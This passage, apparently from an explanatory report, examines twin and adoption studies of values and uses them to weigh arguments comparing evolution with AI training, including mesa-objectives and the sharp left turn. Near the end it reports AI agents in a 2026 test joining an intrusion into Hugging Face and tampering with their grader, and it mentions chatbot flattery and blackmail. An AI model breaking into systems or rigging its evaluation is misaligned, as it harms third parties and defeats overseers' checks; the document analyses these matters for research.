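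The children hardly did. Averaged over eight values, the estimates were:

| Source of variation | Estimate | After correcting for measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic differences | 26% | 37% |
| Environmental influence of parents | 1% | 1% |
| Other environment shared by twins | 7% | 10% |
| Environment not shared by twins | 65% | 50% |

Estimated heritability varied widely between values. It was 47% for achievement and 40% for benevolence (caring for the people around one), but zero for security. For benevolence, the simple method of doubling the difference between the twin correlations fails. Identical twins correlated at 0.50 and same-sex fraternal twins at 0.17, which gives a heritability of 0.66, higher than the identical twins' own correlation. Kandler and colleagues therefore allowed for genes that have an effect only in combination, because identical twins share every combination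 and fraternal twins share few of them.

Parents can teach their children values even if they have little effect on differences between children. Kandler and colleagues note that parents and children both rated power lowest and benevolence highly. If nearly all parents teach that kindness matters more than being in charge, the lesson may shape every child without making children differ from one another, and the method will not detect it.

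Other studies of children give broadly similar figures. Knafo and Spinath, in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, had earlier estimated heritabilities of 34% and 49% for the two dimensions of values among 271 pairs of German twins. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam, in *Values in Middle Childhood*, studied 174 pairs of Israeli seven-year-olds and attributed 29% to 47% of the variation in three groups of values to genes. They found no genetic contribution to openness to change, and the shared environment accounted for 19% of its variation.

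Estimates of the heritability of moral outlook depend partly on the questions asked. *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes Timothy Bates's analysis of answers from 439 identical and 627 fraternal Australian twins. He estimated a heritability of 58% for the commitment to help everyone impartially and 42% for the willingness to harm some people for a greater good. *Testing heritability of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2022) reported strong heritability for five kinds of moral concern in two samples totalling 2,020 people. However, a 2016 study by Kevin Smith and colleagues found the same five concerns neither heritable nor stable over time. A critique on the website of The Righteous Mind, a book by Jonathan Haidt, who helped develop the theory of moral foundations, attributes this result to a very short questionnaire used in the study's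 first round. This is plausible because random errors in the answers make both kinds of twins look less alike.

Shared upbringing sometimes matters more. Among 756 pairs of American twins, its effect on concern for future generations was at least as large as that of genes. Dolan (2024), in *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology*, reports a study in which both genes and environment contributed to the stability of political ideology, but changes in it came largely from the environment.

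### Why heritability does not measure past selection

Selection can remove the variation that heritability measures. Suppose that a genetic variant adds 10 points to a person's liking for sweet food, that each person either has it or lacks it, and that differences in experience contribute a variance of 25. (Variance measures how widely a trait is spread around its average.) If a share p of the population has the variant, the genetic variance is 100 × p × (1 − p), and heritability is that figure divided by the total:

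| Share of people with the variant | Genetic variance | Heritability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 50% |
| 90% | 9 | 26% |
| 99% | about 1 | 4% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

As selection spreads a genetic variant to everyone, the heritability due to that variant falls to zero, although the variant still has the same effect on each person who has it. A twin study may therefore find no genetic influence on a taste that selection has given to everyone. High heritability also does not show that selection favoured a trait, because genes that never affected reproduction can make people differ too.

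Heritability also depends on the environment. If every child had a similar upbringing and the variance from experience fell from 25 to 5, heritability in the first row would rise from 50% to 83% without any change in anyone's genes.

Kandler and colleagues put the heritability of security at zero, meaning they found that genetic differences among these German children did not help to explain why some rated safety higher than others. Evolution may still have contributed to people's wish to be safe.

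### Whether genes can specify a value

The AI researcher Alex Turner, who developed a theory of learned values with Pope, argues that the genome cannot directly specify values that concern complex ideas. His main example is the fear of death. A child has to learn the idea of death, and the brain cells that represent it will probably be in different places in different brains, so genes have no fixed location to attach fear to. Genes can link sensory signals to rewards, because signals from the eye arrive along predictable routes. For example, a built-in circuit could trigger a reward in response to something shaped like a baby's face. Turner concludes that the genome mostly sets up simpler mechanisms, such as reward circuits and learning rules, from which complex values develop.

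Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that this view fits poorly with behaviour genetics, which has found many values to be heritable. He also argued that genes never have to find an idea in an adult brain, because selection keeps whichever variants happen to build a better animal. If having to locate the finished structure were an obstacle, it would also prevent genes from building a spine or a retina. Nobody can work out from the genome how a finger is built either, so in Miller's view our inability to imagine how genes could produce a fear of death is no evidence that they cannot.

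Turner replied that his claim was about development, not about what selection can favour. He accepts that evolution favoured people who avoid dying, and that it can favour genomes that tend to produce minds that care more about their own group. He denies only that genes can specify a circuit that is active if and only if a person is thinking about death. Another participant in the debate contrasted the fear of death with the blink reflex, which babies have at birth, before they have any use for it. Babies are not born afraid of death, let alone wanting banknotes.

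Heritability cannot distinguish between them, because genes can make a value heritable by changing what a person finds rewarding. Suppose that children differ in how rewarding they find new experiences, that these differences are entirely genetic, and that they correlate at 0.6 with how much the children come to value adventure. If twins share no other influences on this value, identical twins will correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and fraternal twins at half that, 0.18. A researcher would correctly report a heritability of 36%, even though no gene specifies anything about adventure itself.

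There is some evidence for such a route through temperament. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) calculated a genetic score for neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset. People's scores correlated with their priorities across Schwartz's whole set of values, but this does not establish that temperament came first.

Genes could also affect what a person notices. Some psychologists think people inherit a tendency to pay extra attention to snake-like shapes, rather than a readiness to fear snakes as such, and that this attention gives them more chances to learn the fear.

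Miller is right that Turner's argument does not rule out detailed inborn preferences. Animals can inherit a great deal; Mayr's cowbird, for example, seeks out other cowbirds without ever having seen one. But we would also expect values to be heritable if Turner were right. Pope's equation holds on either view, because any inborn preferences count as part of the learning process.

### Parents' genes that a child did not inherit

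Each parent passes on only half of their genome, and the other half can still affect the child. A father with genes that make him fond of reading may fill the house with books even if his daughter inherits none of those genes.

Kong, Thorleifsson and colleagues (2018), in *The nature of nurture*, looked for such effects in Iceland. They used polygenic scores for years of education, which add up many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with the trait. For 21,637 people with genetic data from at least one parent, they calculated one score from the variants the parents had passed on and another from those they had not. *The estimation of environmental and genetic parental influences* compares the method to an adoption study, because the variants that were not passed on, like an adoptive parent, can influence a child only through the environment.

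The score for the variants that parents had not passed on predicted the child's education 29.9% as strongly as the score for the variants they had passed on. Inherited variants are also present in the parent, so they can affect the child's education both directly and through the parents and other relatives. About 30% of their total effect is indirect, and the other 70% comes through the child's own genes. Kong and colleagues call the indirect effect "genetic nurture".

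Some geneticists doubt that the family environment fully explains the link between the variants parents don't pass on and their children's education. *Examining the role of common variants in rare neurodevelopmental conditions* notes two objections. If people marry partners with similar genes for schooling, the variants a father doesn't pass on will tend to go with those the mother does. Groups within a country may also differ in their genes and their schools. Neuroscience News' *A Parent’s Genes Can Influence a Child’s Educational Success, Inherited or Not* describes a later analysis of 38,654 families in eight cohorts. The researchers call the effects on education robust. A larger sample makes chance a less likely explanation but does not by itself answer either objection.

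Education is not a value, but parents could influence a child's values in the same way. If they do, a person's own genome will not screen off selection unless the environment is fixed too, as in the feast example, because selection also affected the genes that the parents did not pass on.

A child's genes can also change the child's environment. Vertsberger and colleagues found that children who often played alone and had strong negative emotions were more likely to have trouble with other children later, and that genetic differences partly explained the link. If rejection by classmates then affected what these children came to value, a twin study would count the effect as genetic, even though it depended on how the classmates behaved. Such a study would count the father's books as shared environment, because both twins live with them.

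### Adoptees and immigrants' daughters

Adoptive parents raise children without passing on their genes to them. In 2021 Emily Willoughby, Matt McGue and colleagues published a study of political attitudes in 394 American families, some adoptive and some biological, whose children were by then over 30. For most of the seven attitudes they measured, they found that parents had influenced their children through both genes and environment. The genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, while the environment parents provided mattered most for general political orientation and views about equality.

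This is a larger role for parents than Kandler and colleagues found. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they surveyed people of very different ages about different things. Parents may shape a person's views on taxes more than they shape the wish to be polite or successful.

Migration separates a family from the country where its habits developed. In a 2009 study, the economists Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli used the 1970 US census to examine American-born women aged 30 to 40 whose parents were born abroad. All these women faced American laws and employers, but those whose parents came from countries where more women had jobs tended to work more, and those whose parents came from countries with higher birth rates tended to have more children.

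Fernández and Fogli attributed these differences to culture, meaning the beliefs about women's role that parents had brought with them. They did not measure genes, but women's employment has changed so quickly in many countries that genetic differences are unlikely to be the main reason. The result is another reason not to describe the environment too broadly when assessing Pope's claim, because knowing that a woman grew up in the United States is not enough to know what her mother told her about work and children.

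None of these researchers measured a person's learning process or reward mechanism, and each comparison leaves other things unknown:

| Comparison | What the people have in common | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Identical and fraternal twins | Ancestors, parents, age and household | Separate friends and experiences, and how twins influence each other |
| Children and genes their parents did not pass on | A country and its schools | What the parents did that affected the child |
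| Adoptive and biological families | A country and often a similar standard of living | Conditions in the womb, and often the birth parents' attitudes |
| Daughters of immigrants | American laws and employers | Genes, and what parents taught at home |

Twin studies cannot test Pope's equation. The twins in a pair, identical or fraternal, have the same ancestors and therefore the same selection history, so that history cannot explain any difference between them. Adoptees and immigrants' daughters do differ in ancestry, but without measuring L and R, nobody can tell whether ancestry would still matter once they were fixed.

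### Contraception and smaller families

Birth rates have fallen as the environment changed faster than genes could. According to the United Nations, women worldwide had about five children each on average in 1950 and have a little over two today, about three generations later. In the feast example, even strong selection on a value raised the share of the gene that made that value easier to learn by only about 2.5 percentage points in a generation. Selection is therefore very unlikely to have changed human reward mechanisms enough to explain the fall. Contraception, schooling, the cost of raising children and the survival of more infants all changed how people act on the same wants.

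Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI, thinks writers who compare evolution with AI training exaggerate when they cite contraception, as they often do, as proof that people no longer pursue what selection favoured. He argues that a desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because a baby dies if nobody wants to look after it. Selection also gave people the desires to have children and to protect them, and most people still have both. He cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any.

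Limiting family size is not new either. Sotala cites anthropologists' accounts of foraging peoples who killed or abandoned infants they could not support. The Ache of Paraguay did this to about a fifth of their children, and among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one study ended in infanticide. Nomadic foragers can find small children a burden and have fewer of them than neighbouring farmers, who can put them to work. Sotala infers that people evolved to weigh having children against other aims according to circumstances, and that they still do.

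In reply, a critic accepted that people have kept the motives selection gave them, but stressed that these motives now lead to far fewer children. Foragers who limited their family size presumably still replaced themselves, whereas many modern populations do not. Sotala agrees that the consequences have changed, but objects to the stronger claim that human behaviour has diverged completely from what selection favoured.

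His evidence supports that limited conclusion. It shows that people in very different societies have adjusted how many children they raise. However, recent foragers are an imperfect guide to our distant ancestors, and nobody measured what these parents found rewarding. Most people still want children, but we can't infer from that how many they want or what they will give up to have them.

Contraception may also change what selection favours. When sex reliably led to pregnancy, a person with little wish for children could still have many. Where people can choose, the number of children they have depends more on how much they want them. If some of the variation in that wish is genetic, later generations could want children more than people do today.

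## How much evolutionary evidence tells us when the learning process is partly unknown

Pope's equation assumes complete knowledge of a person's learning process, reward mechanism and environment. In practice, researchers use choices, answers to questions and brain scans to infer what rewards a person, and all of these can mislead. So researchers may still learn something from evolutionary history, as in the thrush example.

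### A test that is right four times in five

In the first causal-graph example, the probability that people have a mechanism that responds intensely to sugar is 0.9 after strong selection and 0.2 after weak selection. The mechanism raises the probability of loving honey cake from 0.3 to 0.8. Suppose a researcher cannot observe the mechanism but has a test for it that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the mechanism is present.

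If a woman tests positive, the probability that she has the mechanism is

- after strong selection, (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.97
- after weak selection, (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.50

The probability that she loves honey cake is then about 0.79 after strong selection and 0.55 after weak selection. Ancestry still makes a difference of 0.24, compared with 0.35 with no test and zero with a perfect test. The difference remains because the mechanism is rare after weak selection, so half of the positive results in that case are false.

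Repeating the test reduces the difference to about 0.10 after two positive results and 0.03 after three, if the errors are independent. If the woman misunderstands the same question every time, asking it again does not reduce the difference.

### What a complete mediator guarantees

Information theory offers a general way to compare these sources of evidence. The mutual information between two variables, written I, measures how much one reveals about the other. Its unit is the bit, which is what someone gains by learning the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. According to the data-processing inequality, if S affects V only through R, then

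I(S; V) ≤ I(R; V)

Because R screens off S, knowing both S and R gives the same information about V as knowing R alone. Knowing both also gives at least as much information about V as knowing S alone, so S cannot carry more information about V than R does.

If half of the people in the example descend from each kind of ancestor, the figures are:

| What the observer knows | Information about the value |
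|---|---|
| Selection history | 0.09 bits |
| Result of one test | 0.07 bits |
| Selection history and test result | 0.12 bits |
| The reward mechanism itself | 0.19 bits |

The test gives the observer less information than selection history does, even though it measures the nearer cause. This is consistent with the inequality, which compares selection history with the mechanism itself, not with an imperfect measurement of it. The test would have to be right slightly more than 85% of the time to be more informative than selection history.

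The inequality also requires a complete mediator. In the example, R is the only route from selection to the value, but for real people the mediator has to include every factor on the earlier list.

### The argument from genetic fitness

Pope made his claim in a dispute about a different prediction. The dispute was over how an AI system's aims will relate to the goal its developers used in training, and what we can learn about that from human evolution.

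Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe the problem in general terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A training algorithm adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that the network scores well on a criterion called the base objective. The network may then search for plans that score well on its own criterion, called the mesa-objective. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door.

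Hubinger and colleagues used evolution as an illustration. Selection favours genetic fitness, but the brains it produced pursue other things, and some people choose to have no children. They called this an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but did not expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, relied more heavily on the comparison. He argued that even training a system hard on an exact criterion does not make it pursue that criterion in new surroundings. His example was natural selection, which applied a very simple criterion that humans do not explicitly pursue. He described this as the only case we know about.

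### Pope's five reasons

Pope used the screening-off claim to separate evidence about how genetic fitness relates to human values from evidence about how a person's learning process, reward circuitry and environment relate to that person's values. He gave five reasons for preferring the second kind.

Pope first compared how closely learning and evolution each resemble AI training. Training changes an AI system's network directly, as learning changes a brain, whereas evolution changes genes, which build a learner that then acquires values. The genome also has far fewer parameters than a brain or a modern network, and he thought that the number of parameters strongly affects how a system learns.

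His next two reasons are the amount and variety of the evidence. Billions of people have lived, with somewhat different brains and upbringings, whereas the human species evolved once. Critics could object that humans cover only a tiny part of the range of possible minds. Pope agreed, but replied that a single case of evolution covers even less.

Comparing billions of people with one species overstates how much more evidence human learning provides. People share most of their design, so each additional person adds little to what we know about learners in general. If every pair among a billion observations has a correlation of 0.1, their average is about as precise as the average of ten independent observations. Evolution has also produced many other species with reward mechanisms, including the rats that preferred saccharin to glucose. But differences between people can show how a change in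 upbringing or reward alters values, which we cannot learn from the human species as a single case.

Pope's fourth reason is that human learning is easier to study than evolution. Researchers can experiment on learning as it happens, but they know little about which pressures acted on our ancestors. In the honey example, this uncertainty makes the evolutionary evidence less informative. Suppose that strong and weak selection are equally common and that the researcher has only a reconstruction of a woman's selection history, which is right 80% of the time. After a positive test, the reconstruction changes the probability that she loves honey cake by about 0.13, rather than 0.24. If the reconstruction is right only 60% of the time, the change is 0.04.

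The fifth reason is that evolution could not have made people value genetic fitness. Nobody in the ancestral environment had the concept, so people did not vary in how much they valued it, and selection cannot act on a trait that does not vary. Turner made the same point in terms of learning. If a reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, it cannot build a value around something a person never thinks about. Lollipops and other people are easy to learn about, so values form around them readily.

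This reason is more specific than the others because it identifies a cause of the failure, and we can check whether that cause is present in AI training. It is often absent, because language models learn from text that discusses kindness, honesty and even genetic fitness. But having a concept is necessary, not sufficient, for valuing it, since most people who learn about genetic fitness today do not adopt it as their goal.

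Pope then gave rough weights to the sources of evidence about how training relates to goals:

- about 60% for human learning
- about 4% for human evolution
- about 36% for everything else, including economics, politics, game theory and existing results in machine learning

He said he had not considered these weights very deeply. He later said that, after learning more about deep learning theory, he had shifted a lot of weight towards current machine learning results, but he gave no new figures. The original weights make human learning 15 times as important as evolution. They summarise his judgement and do not follow from the screening-off equation.

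Pope thought human learning showed a fairly direct relationship between rewards and values. Someone who grew up loving dogs will probably not want a future without them, even after gaining great power. But Pope did not conclude that people simply pursue reward, since most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure if it also killed a family member. So his preferred evidence also includes a gap between reward and the resulting values, though it is smaller and more predictable than the gap between fitness and values.

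### Byrnes and the role of the engineer

Pope drew on an earlier argument by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with broadly human-level abilities. Byrnes divided the analogy with evolution into three assumptions:

- An outer algorithm searches automatically for an inner one.
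- The outer algorithm does most of the design work, so that people do not understand how the inner one operates.
- The inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, without further help from the outer one.

Byrnes expected AGI to satisfy at most two of these conditions. Engineers may use automated search to adjust a few settings, but then they have done most of the design themselves. Or the outer algorithm may keep running while the system thinks, as a person keeps learning throughout a conversation, but then the inner algorithm is not intelligent on its own.

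Byrnes preferred to compare the human genome with the code that programmers write, learning within a lifetime with training, and an adult's thinking with the trained system. In this comparison, human engineers take the place of evolution. He noted that the Wright brothers studied soaring birds but did not breed generations of flying machines. He also argued that automated search suits algorithms that are complicated and take little computation to run, such as those that label images. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles and take a great deal of computation to run.

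The analogy with evolution would work better if a search designed the learning algorithm and people couldn't explain the result. Byrnes thought that unlikely. His argument is about how people will build AGI, not whether it will be safe. He said he had no idea whether safety would be easier if a search or people designed the algorithm, and he expected serious problems with the system's goals either way.

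### Pope and Mowshowitz on what counts as evidence

In 2023 Pope applied similar reasoning to the "sharp left turn", a predicted jump in AI systems' general abilities during which the methods that had kept them aligned stop working. People who expect such a jump often cite the rapid rise of human civilisation. Pope attributed that rise to a peculiarity of evolution, which is that in most species everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Once human culture could preserve even one part in 10,000 of that learning, knowledge grew about 100,000 times faster than it could through genes. AI developers do not waste learning on that scale, so Pope saw no reason to expect a similar leap.

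He compared evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. Their cars explode, but other companies can learn nothing about their own cars from this. He thought the gap between fitness and human values was similarly uninformative. On his account, ancestral and modern people are separate training runs, in which similar learners started afresh with different experiences, rather than a single run that began on the savannah and then moved to cities.

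Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, objected that this standard is too strict. If understanding the mechanism in one case made that case irrelevant to every case with a different mechanism, we would have to discard most arguments from comparison. As a test, he imagined a world where civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness. He thought it would be crazy not to expect something different from AI in that world, so what actually happened must be evidence.

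Mowshowitz also questioned the claim that modern people are fresh training runs. The claim explains why they differ from their ancestors, but it treats only the inner learner as the system and ignores the outer process that shaped it. On this view, the system's values depend on the details of its training. He did not find this reassuring, because developers keep changing the data and methods they use to train more capable systems.

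Pope replied that an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true. He thought the human leap was almost certain whether or not powerful learners generally tend to leap, so it was little evidence that they do. He argued that we should build a causal model of human evolution and another of AI development, use the human outcome to revise the first, and carry over only what the two models share, rather than judge by how similar the two processes are.

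Pope used the example of a common principle that a stronger learning algorithm running for longer makes more progress. The principle predicts that current trends will continue when applied to a model of AI development, but it predicts a sudden leap when applied to a model of evolution that includes the arrival of culture. Observing that leap therefore confirms the principle without implying that AI will leap too. He thought he could learn more from brains than from evolution. For instance, brains need far less data than the language models of the time, so more efficient ways of learning must exist.

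The counterfactual test is compatible with Pope's main point. Suppose we give a 50% probability to the hypothesis that powerful learners always make such a leap. If humans had a 95% chance of making one even without a general tendency, seeing the leap raises the hypothesis's probability only to about 51%. A gradual history would have refuted the hypothesis. So Mowshowitz is right that a different history should have changed our minds, but the actual history may still be very weak evidence.

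But Pope's claim of "no evidence" requires great confidence in his explanation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that his account of culture is wrong. Without a general tendency, the leap had a 95% chance of happening if his account is right, but only a 20% chance if it is wrong. The overall chance of the leap without a general tendency is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80, and seeing the leap raises the probability of the hypothesis to about 56%. As with the test for the sugar mechanism, history is again some evidence when the mechanism is uncertain.

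### When the relation itself is the evidence

Screening off alone, without any of the five reasons, does not show that human evolution is irrelevant to AI. Screening off is about predicting a person's values, which is a different question from how a criterion relates to the values it produces.

In the two-level model, selection favoured an effort of 2, but a descendant surrounded by more sugar learned an effort of 6. The mismatch between 2 and 6 is the evidence of how well selection passes on its target. Once we fix the descendant's reward and environment, her effort is 6 whatever the target was, so we can't learn from that calculation how well the target was passed on.

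The same argument would also rule out the evidence Pope prefers, because the present state of a person's brain screens off their rewards and upbringing too. Hubinger and colleagues similarly observe that once an AI system has been trained, its output no longer depends on the base objective. But researchers still have to compare the reward with the result to learn whether rewarding honest answers produces an honest system.

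Pope's conclusion therefore depends on his five reasons, and the equation only helps him sort the evidence. It is a separate question whether fitness relates to human values much as a training objective relates to an AI system's aims.

Most of the criticism is compatible with one conclusion, that selection by some criterion can produce beings that do not aim to satisfy it. *The evolution argument sucks* accepts this but rejects anything stronger. Evolution is a single case, so it can show that this outcome is possible but not how often it happens.

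The post also compares relying on evolution to estimating a current war's casualties from the average of past wars, when even poor evidence about the war itself would be better. We can now study AI systems directly, so on this view evolution should carry little weight. This is convincing for systems and situations that researchers can test. Predictions about much more capable systems also require extrapolation, though results from actual training are still a closer starting point than evolution.

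Some defenders use evolution to notice features of training that could produce unintended goals, not as statistical evidence. They think one can then set evolution aside and study those features. A critic answered that the comparison is useful only if evolution and training share the relevant mechanisms, and that calling both "optimisation" does not establish this.

Even the supposed failure is disputable. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, a 2023 post, treats humans as an enormous success because, by its measure, they are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. The post argues that if greater intelligence usually broke the link with reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that died out. It adds that noble families' concern with bloodlines looks rather like a conscious pursuit of fitness.

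A critic replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their alternatives. A gene that slightly reduces everyone's reproduction will still spread if its carriers have slightly more children than other members of the species, even if the species shrinks or dies out. Population size is therefore a poor measure of what selection favours. The critic is right about selection within a species, but it does not follow that people ignore reproduction entirely. Sotala's evidence that most people still want children counts against that.

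### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made human evolution a central example in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) summarised their core argument as the claim that knowing how selection or training produced a mind tells us little about what it will want in different circumstances. On this argument, it would have been hard to predict that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception, and it is similarly hard to predict what today's AI systems will want once they are far more powerful.

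Yudkowsky and Soares explain this in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Squirrels hoard nuts without planning to survive the winter and reproduce. Such planning would have required a sophisticated brain, and their ancestors had to survive before they could have one, so selection favoured a simple urge. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human ancestors similarly acquired a liking for sweet tastes before anyone understood nutrition, and that people kept it when they became clever enough to make junk food.

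This account shares Pope's view that our ancestors lacked the concept of fitness, but leads to a different conclusion, that an AI system might also acquire shallow drives before it can understand what its developers want, and keep them as it becomes more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that chatbots' tendency to flatter users is such a drive. They add that training data may not distinguish between helping people and making people say they have been helped, so a system that understands both could still pursue the wrong one.

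Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that evolution resembles training an algorithm that then trains a network, so it would be no surprise if the network's behaviour were hard to predict from the outer algorithm's objective. But developers train an AI system directly, using an objective and data they know, and training adjusts every parameter. Barnett et al. think this makes the results much more predictable. As a human parallel, they suggest that a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

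Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also part of the online material, but think it makes matters worse. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, too little to specify every situation in which lying is advantageous. It was simpler for genes to make people really care about honesty and friendship. Gradient descent can store an immense number of separate conversational patterns, so it has less need for such a general solution, and a system might learn to say friendly things without becoming friendly.

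Neither side can settle this by pointing to the genome's small size. Direct adjustment gives developers closer control over what a system does during training, which favours Barnett and colleagues when later situations resemble the training ones. In very different situations, a system's behaviour depends on which of many possible motives produced its good behaviour in training, and closer control over behaviour does not by itself identify that motive.

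Barnett and colleagues, who run an AI company, also complain that the book offers no theory that anyone could test on existing systems. They write that millions of people use AI in situations absent from its training data and rarely catch it plotting against them. They consider the harmful behaviour cited in the book's online material, such as blackmail and flattery, recognisably human rather than alien. Human-like behaviour is not necessarily safe, but their demand for predictions about current systems is reasonable.

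The philosopher William MacAskill emphasised that developers, unlike evolution, can test a system in many environments, choose situations designed to expose bad behaviour, look inside the network to some extent, and train it not to seek power. A defender of the book answered that these are advantages of the whole development process, whereas the comparison with evolution concerns a single training run. The book's pessimism also depends on further premises, such as that some problems appear only after a system has reflected on its goals or built other systems. Testing beforehand may miss these problems if the premises are true, but the comparison with evolution gives no independent reason to accept those premises.

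*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes dog breeding as the closer comparison. Breeders choose both the environment and the traits they reward, as AI developers do. Over about ten thousand years, this produced animals that respond warmly to human faces and, in many breeds, rarely attack people unprompted. The post acknowledges that a superintelligent dog might still replace its owners with better ones. It also notes that learning within a human lifetime makes small, targeted changes, as gradient descent does and breeding does not, but that parents cannot choose what a child's brain finds rewarding.

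### When selection acts on trained systems

Natural selection cannot pass on what an animal learned, but people can copy a trained AI system together with everything it has learned. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model an environment that copies some systems and discards others according to their behaviour.

Brennan and colleagues begin with an incident in the summer of 2026. During a test at the AI company OpenAI, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding or tampering with the system that graded them. This misbehaviour was more serious than the cases Barnett and colleagues discussed in 2025, but Brennan and colleagues caution that the incident does not establish how the agents acquired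 their behaviour.

In their model, each copy of an agent either completes its task or obeys a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%, and the reward is the same for every copy. Copies that make the wrong choice leave no successors. Suppose that each rewarded copy leaves two. Over ten generations, eight of which reward the task, the results are:

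- If every copy always chooses the task, the whole line disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct.
- If half of the copies choose each action, the line ends at its original size (2¹⁰ × 0.5¹⁰ = 1).
- If 80% choose the task, the line grows to almost seven times its original size (2¹⁰ × 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 6.9).

The line grows fastest when the copies choose each action in proportion to how often the environment rewards it. A single copy would be rewarded more often if it always chose the task, so the behavior that spreads differs from the one that would be best for each copy alone.

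Brennan and colleagues then let the agents learn these frequencies from experience and pass what they learn to their copies. With enough experience, the agents approach the balance the environment rewards. Later training that rewards only the task can undo this, but it takes longer to do so if the earlier experience was extensive and the agent retains it. Experiments with small neural networks illustrate these effects, but they do not show that deployed language models work the same way.

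Pope's point about fresh training runs does not apply to such copies, because they do not start learning again from scratch. Selection also acts directly on learned behaviour, so the two-level structure that separates evolution from human values is missing. In this respect, the model resembles cultural transmission more than genetic inheritance.

Another participant in the dispute compared evolution with the whole field of AI research, in which developers keep some designs and abandon others. Pope rejected the comparison because programmers choose designs for reasons that have no counterpart in natural selection. His objection is weaker when an automatic process copies the systems that score best, but even then the people who set the scoring rule can change it.

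Screening off still holds in Brennan and colleagues' setting. Someone who knew exactly how a copy worked and what situation it faced could predict its behaviour without knowing which of its predecessors had been copied. So far, researchers can only partly read a large network's motives from its parameters. Until they can do better, a record of which behaviour led to copying would help them predict what the network will do.
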